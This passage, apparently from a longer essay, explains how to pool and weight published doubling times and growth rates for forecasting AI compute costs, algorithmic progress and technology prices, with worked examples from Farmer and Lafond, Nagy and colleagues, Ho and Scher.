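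A single jump can also look like a change in slope. If an index rises 10 points a year and one exceptional model adds 5 more, the year's growth is 15 points, or 1.5 times the old rate, even though the underlying rate is unchanged. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the results for Anthropic's public models alone. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Later models do help to distinguish a jump from a change in slope, since growth would return to the old rate after a single jump. But outsiders can't fully check the choice of break or the alternatives to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had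 found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

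## How should a forecaster weigh several doubling times?

A forecaster usually finds several published doubling times, fitted to different metrics over different periods, and needs one rate or one range. The averaging itself is easy. Most mistakes come from putting figures for different quantities into one average, or from treating a precise estimate of the past rate as a precise forecast. This procedure guards against both:

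1. Name the quantity to forecast, including its metric, what it holds fixed and the dates the forecast covers.
2. Sort the published estimates. Keep those that measure this quantity, convert those that differ from it by a factor with a known growth rate, and discard the rest.
3. Pool what remains as growth rates, counting estimates from the same data as one.
4. Widen the range, because the quantity will stray from its trend in future as it has in the past.

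A company forecasting how much the cost of a fixed amount of AI computation will fall over three years needs a trend in operations per dollar for AI chips. It can rule out the nine-month doubling time for the largest AI supercomputers, which includes growth in budgets, and the trend for ordinary processors, which describes different chips. Epoch AI's 30 months and Coyle and Hampton's 44 months both describe GPUs, but they are two fits to the same data. Epoch AI's current figure of 21 months covers only 2023 to 2025. The company has to judge which past years the next three will resemble. If it can't tell, it can average the growth rates for 21 and 30 months, which gives a doubling every 25 months.

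Some estimates can be converted to different units. For example, if the compute needed to reach a fixed text-prediction error falls 3-fold a year and computation per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, the dollar cost of reaching that error falls about 4.5-fold a year. The converted rate is less certain than either of the rates it combines. If the errors in those two growth rates are independent, their squared standard errors add.

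### Three averages of the same two figures

Suppose two credible estimates put a quantity's doubling time at 6 months and 24 months. Over ten years, the first implies 20 doublings, or about million-fold growth, and the second implies 5 doublings, or 32-fold growth. A forecaster could average the estimates in three obvious ways.

| What the forecaster averages | Calculation | Growth in ten years |
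|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | 15 months, so 8 doublings | 256-fold |
| Growth rates | 12.5 doublings | About 5,800-fold |
| Outcomes | Half of 1,048,576 + 32 | About 524,000-fold |

The three methods give 1.7-fold, 2.4-fold and 2.7-fold growth after one year, so the choice of method hardly matters for a short forecast, but it changes a ten-year forecast 2,000-fold.

Averaging growth rates makes sense if both figures are noisy measurements of one steady rate. It also gives the right total growth if the quantity will grow at each rate for five years.

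If one of the two estimates is right, with equal odds for each, growth will not be 5,800-fold. That figure is 181 times too high if the slow estimate is right and 181 times too low if the fast one is. The expected value is 524,000-fold, but this is about half of the fast case, and the slow estimate barely affects it. A forecaster should therefore report both cases.

Averaging doubling times is usually a mistake, but it gives the expected wait for a fixed amount of growth. A 1,000-fold increase takes about ten doublings, which is 5 years if the doubling time is 6 months and 20 years if it is 24 months. If the two are equally likely, the expected wait is 12.5 years, or ten doublings at the average doubling time of 15 months.

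### Weights

Estimates of the same growth rate usually differ in precision. Inverse-variance weighting accounts for this by giving each estimate a weight of 1/s², where s is its standard error. Suppose study A's estimate is 0.35 a year with a standard error of 0.05, and study B's is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.10. The weights are 400 and 100, so the pooled rate is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.40 a year. Its standard error is 1/√500, or about 0.045, which is smaller than either study's.

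That calculation assumes both studies measure the same true rate. Random-effects weighting assumes instead that each series has its own true rate, scattered around a common average with variance v. The squared difference between two estimates should then average s₁² + s₂² + 2v. Here the squared difference is 0.0625 and s₁² + s₂² is 0.0125, which leaves 0.05 for 2v, so v is 0.025. Each estimate's weight becomes 1/(s² + v).

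| Method | Weight on A | Weight on B | Pooled rate | Doubling time, with two standard errors either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance | 80% | 20% | 0.40 | 21 months (17–27) |
| Random effects | 56% | 44% | 0.46 | 18 months (12–39) |

Random effects make the weights more equal because measuring one series precisely helps little in estimating the others. The pooled rate is the average for a family of series, and a new series in that family could grow much faster or slower. In this example, a range of two standard deviations on either side of the pooled rate gives the next series a doubling time between 10 months and 12 years. Two studies are far too few to estimate v reliably, so a forecaster with only two should try several values of v.

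Both methods assume that the errors are independent. If n estimates each have a standard error of s and their errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of their average is

s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n).

The average of four independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.4, has a standard error of 0.2. If the errors of each pair of estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the average is 0.35, and adding more estimates of the same kind would never bring it below 0.33.

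Estimates of algorithmic progress share a lot of data. Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI's database. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues took the growth of frontier compute from the organisation's list of notable models. Two more of the published rates come from Ho's papers. An error in the compute figures could therefore affect several estimates at once. Estimates based on published systems also omit many of the same systems, because their developers don't disclose compute.

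### Pooling four rates of algorithmic progress

Four published estimates of how much the compute needed falls each year are factors of 2.1, 3, 6 and 16. The natural logarithms of these factors average 1.60, which corresponds to a factor of about 5 a year, or a halving of the compute needed every five months. This is near the middle of the published estimates.

| Yearly factor | What the estimate describes |
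|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gain from better algorithms over LSTMs, at the growing compute of 2012–2023, without better data |
| 3 | Fall in pre-training compute for a fixed text-prediction error, 2012–2023 |
| 6 | Fall in training compute for a fixed score on many benchmarks since 2023, without distilled systems |
| 16 | The same kind of fall on a ten-benchmark index, 2023–2025, with distilled systems included |

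A rate of 5 describes none of these. It is more than twice the estimate for algorithms alone and less than a third of the estimate for catch-up. For a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, that rate implies that developers will need 8 × 10²² FLOP in three years. At the catch-up rate of 16 times a year, they would need 2.4 × 10²¹, about 33 times less. A government relying on the pooled rate of 5 would expect small groups to reach that capability much later than Scher's data suggest.

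The result also depends on which estimates the forecaster lists. Adding Hernandez and Brown's 1.7 for image recognition lowers the pooled factor to 4. Replacing Scher's median of 16 with his weighted average of 57 raises it to nearly 7. Neither change reflects new information about the rate the forecaster wants to know.

A random-effects model would give the average a wide interval that reflects the uncertainty fairly well, but it wouldn't justify using the average. The four rates differ for known reasons, such as whether they include post-training and distillation, so they aren't random draws from a family. A forecaster who knows the reasons can pick the estimate that fits the question.

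### How far a steady trend can miss

Even a perfectly measured past rate leaves the future uncertain. Farmer and Lafond worked out by how much, using their random walk with drift, in which each year's random shock is permanent. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and forecasts n years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the error has two parts:

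- The n future shocks add up, which contributes a variance of K²n.
- The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and its error grows in proportion to n, which contributes K²n²/m.

Together they give

variance of the forecast error = K²(n + n²/m).

The shocks add more to the forecast error than the drift estimate does until the forecast horizon is longer than the data series. When K is estimated from m yearly changes, the squared error is larger by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and about 1.05 for forty.

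Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from each past year in turn. They estimated the drift from only the previous five yearly changes, forecast every later year in the record and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Their data allowed 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. They divided each error by the technology's own K to put all 53 technologies on one scale. The errors grew with the forecast's length much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

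They explained the excess by assuming that shocks persist, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. A parameter θ measures the persistence, and the variance becomes

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(n + n²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

When θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. A value of 0.63 matched the observed errors at nearly every forecast length. Estimating θ from the individual series instead gave an average of only about 0.25, which was too low to match the errors. The value of 0.63 may therefore reflect something else, such as occasional lasting changes in the trend. This hardly matters for setting the width of an interval, since the errors were that large whatever caused them.

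The backtest probably overstates forecast accuracy a little, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster in the middle of the record couldn't have known which technologies would qualify. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slower than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this.

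### A worked interval

In Farmer and Lafond's series for the price of a transistor, the log price has a drift of −0.50 a year, which halves the price about every 17 months. The standard deviation of the 37 yearly changes in log price, K, is 0.24. The central forecast is that the price will fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, over ten years. The 95% range depends on which errors the forecaster includes.

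| Errors included | Fall in price over ten years |
|---|---|
| Error in the drift | 67-fold to 330-fold |
| Error in the drift, plus future shocks | 27-fold to 820-fold |
| The same, with θ at 0.63 | 15-fold to 1,500-fold |

Many published doubling times come with a range that covers only the error in the trend. Here that range spans a factor of 5, while the full range spans a factor of 100. Under the full range, the price could halve on average anywhere from every 11 months to every 31 months, even with 38 years of data.

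Memory chip prices had a similar drift, −0.45, but K was 0.38, so the same calculation gives a fall of between 2.3-fold and 3,500-fold. A forecaster who compared only the two halving times, 17 and 18 months, would miss that memory prices were much harder to predict.

The company buying AI chips can use the same method. The earlier forecast that a $1 million job would cost about $300,000 in three years, with a range of $230,000 to $410,000, used the 90% interval for the trend alone. The chip series is too short to show how much yearly changes vary, so the estimate of K comes from other technologies. Across those Farmer and Lafond studied, K is roughly 0.02 + 0.76 × the growth rate, which gives 0.32 for a rate of 0.40. Nvidia's data-centre chips improved at the same pace from 2016 to 2025, so m is 9. With these values, the 90% range is about $80,000 to $1.15 million.

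That is a wide range for a three-year forecast, and it may be too wide. Using the transistor series' K of 0.24 narrows it to between $110,000 and $820,000. Either way, the company should plan for a real chance that the price exceeds $410,000.

A long record of improvement doesn't rule out a bad outcome. Solar module prices had fallen about 10% a year over the 33 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond used, yet they forecast a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The formula can also compare two trends. Suppose a rival technology cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and its price never changed. If solar prices kept falling at their trend rate, they would match the rival's in 11 years. But the chance that solar would be cheaper by 2030 is only about 72%.

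### Time or production as the cause

Using a doubling time assumes that progress depends on elapsed time. The main alternative is the learning curve, or Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production. Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft in 1936. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both approaches, along with four other laws, on cost and production data for 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year and scored its forecasts for later years.

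Wright's law forecast best, closely followed by the time-based law, a generalised Moore's law. Goddard's law, which relies on annual production, did worse at short range. A law by Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production fitted the past well, but its errors on later years were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Time and cumulative production rise together, so fitting the law to past data can't separate their effects.

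The two leading laws performed alike because production of nearly every technology grew roughly exponentially. Suppose cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year and cumulative production grows at 0.20. Cost then falls in proportion to production raised to the power 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, so each doubling of production cuts cost by 29%. Both laws fit this history perfectly and give different forecasts only if production growth changes. If that growth rate dropped to 0.10, the time-based law would still predict that cost halves every 7 years, while Wright's law would predict that it halves every 14.

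Lafond and colleagues found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging their forecasts would remove little of the error. A forecaster also can't treat agreement between them as independent confirmation, because both extrapolate from the same cost data.

The choice could matter more for AI, where spending has grown unusually fast. If chip makers or AI developers cut their investment, a calendar trend would not reflect it. There is little evidence from chips on this point. A forum commenter, with a language model's help, plotted Moore's law against cumulative investment up to about 2010 and found that calendar time fitted slightly better. But investment rose throughout those years, so this comparison has the same problem as the 62 technologies.

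Nagy and colleagues also found that forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so knowing that a series is erratic is more useful than knowing which law to apply. Uncertainty also grows quickly over time. They forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges cover typical deviations, so the actual cost could fall outside them.

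Nagy and colleagues used random effects on the errors, not on the rates of progress. Each technology's errors have their own starting level and growth rate, both drawn from a shared distribution with three parameters. Fitting the 62 technologies separately would have taken 124 parameters.

### Two judgements from overlapping evidence

Ho and Scher have each combined the evidence on algorithmic progress into an overall judgement. Ho estimated the 10-fold yearly fall in compute given earlier, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an interval of 2 to 200, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit.

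Scher had previously believed a rate of 3 and moved most of the way towards his own measured rates of 16 to 57, without fully adopting them. He also counted the slower fall in the price of running AI models as a small reason to go lower, although prices aren't directly comparable with training compute. A forecaster can sensibly let an estimate of a different quantity shift a judgement a little in this way, without including it in the average.

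Both intervals are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so it is easy to combine them.

| Method | Central factor | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher | 20 | 2–200 |
| Inverse-variance weights, assuming independence | 13 | 3–47 |
| Equal mixture of the two distributions | 13 | 2–110 |

Inverse-variance weighting produces a narrower interval than either Ho's or Scher's, which would be justified only if they had looked at separate evidence. But Ho's essay lists Scher's result among its sources, and Scher had drawn on Ho's papers. The mixture assumes that they read much the same material but disagree about how far to trust it, and its interval reflects that disagreement. Both methods give a central value of 13, so they differ only in how much uncertainty they assign to it.

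The two judgements also differ slightly in coverage, since only Ho's is meant to include the compute used for post-training. Neither is presented as very precise, and Ho wrote that his numbers might change with what he had for breakfast.

### A forecast with a date

Scher turned his judgement into a prediction that others could check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025 and trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 65.9 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. He predicted how little training compute a model scoring at least 65 would need a year later.

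Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, offered a rival forecast in the comments. Scher had answered Shah's objections by rerunning his analysis, and had proposed a bet. Shah replied that settling a bet would take more time than it was worth unless the stakes reached six or seven figures, and gave his numbers instead.

| Forecaster | Least compute for a score of 65 by 29 September 2026 | 80% interval | Implied yearly factor |
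|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² – 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20 (2–200) |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² – 10²⁴ | 13 (4–63) |

Scher and Shah argued at length about method, yet their central forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6, and Scher remarked on how similar they were. But Shah took Scher's data at face value, so the similarity isn't independent support. Shah also expected the measured fall to overstate real catch-up progress, since later models may do better on benchmarks than in use. He could therefore forecast a 13-fold fall while believing that the underlying rate was lower.

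The deadline has passed, but the published scores can't settle the forecast because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index. By September 2026 it was using version 4.3, and the highest score late that month was 58, by Claude Opus 5.5. A 2025 model's 65.9 clearly belongs to a different scale. Read literally on the current version, the forecast has no answer, because no model had reached 65. Shah made the forecast assuming the index would behave predictably for a year.

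Someone could still score the forecast by running the 2025 version of the tests on efficient models released before the deadline. It would be easier to find the least compute used to train any model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current version, but the mix of tests has changed, so the result could favour or penalise newer models. Both approaches need training-compute figures, which many developers don't publish. A forecaster who wants a checkable claim should name the date and either the version of the index or a fixed set of tests.

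### When to pool and when to choose

Ho argues for looking at many measures together. Estimates of algorithmic progress come from different approaches, yet nearly all imply that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, and he doubts this is a coincidence. Defenders and critics of Moore's law could each find a price series to suit them, and pooling also limits this kind of cherry-picking. Nagy and colleagues add that with many independent datasets, the biases in each are more likely to cancel.

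Ho's argument gives stronger support for the loose conclusion that progress is fast than for any pooled number. He concedes that the approaches share weaknesses, and the uncertainty around the individual estimates runs from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Pooling cancels biases only if they point in different directions. Pre-training estimates all leave out post-training, so they are all too low as estimates of total progress, and averaging more of them doesn't fix that.

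A forecaster can balance bias against noise by giving each estimate a weight of 1/(s² + d²), where s is its standard error and d is the likely gap between the rate it measures and the rate the forecaster wants. If the target is catch-up progress, Scher's median of 16 measures the right quantity but is noisy, with a standard error of perhaps 1.0 in the growth rate. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure of 3 has a standard error of only about 0.32, but it covers only pre-training.

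Weighting by precision alone gives 3.5 times a year, because the estimate of the wrong quantity is much more precise than the estimate of the right one. Setting d at 1.5 for the pre-training figure, a gap of about 4.5-fold a year, cuts its weight from 91% to 30% and raises the pooled rate to nearly 10 times a year. That is probably still too low, because the formula treats the gap as equally likely to go either way, but post-training gains come on top of pre-training gains. A forecaster with a decent estimate of the post-training gains should add them to the pre-training figure before pooling. Without one, it is simpler to use Scher's figure with its full uncertainty.

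Pooling works much better for the parts of a forecast that different series plausibly share. Farmer and Lafond estimated drift and K separately for each technology, since transistors and beer don't improve at the same rate. They pooled only θ, because most of the series are too short to estimate it individually, and one value that is somewhat wrong for each technology gives better forecasts than 53 values that are mostly noise. A forecaster with a short AI series can likewise take the growth rate from the one metric that matches the question and estimate the likely size of the errors from all the other series.
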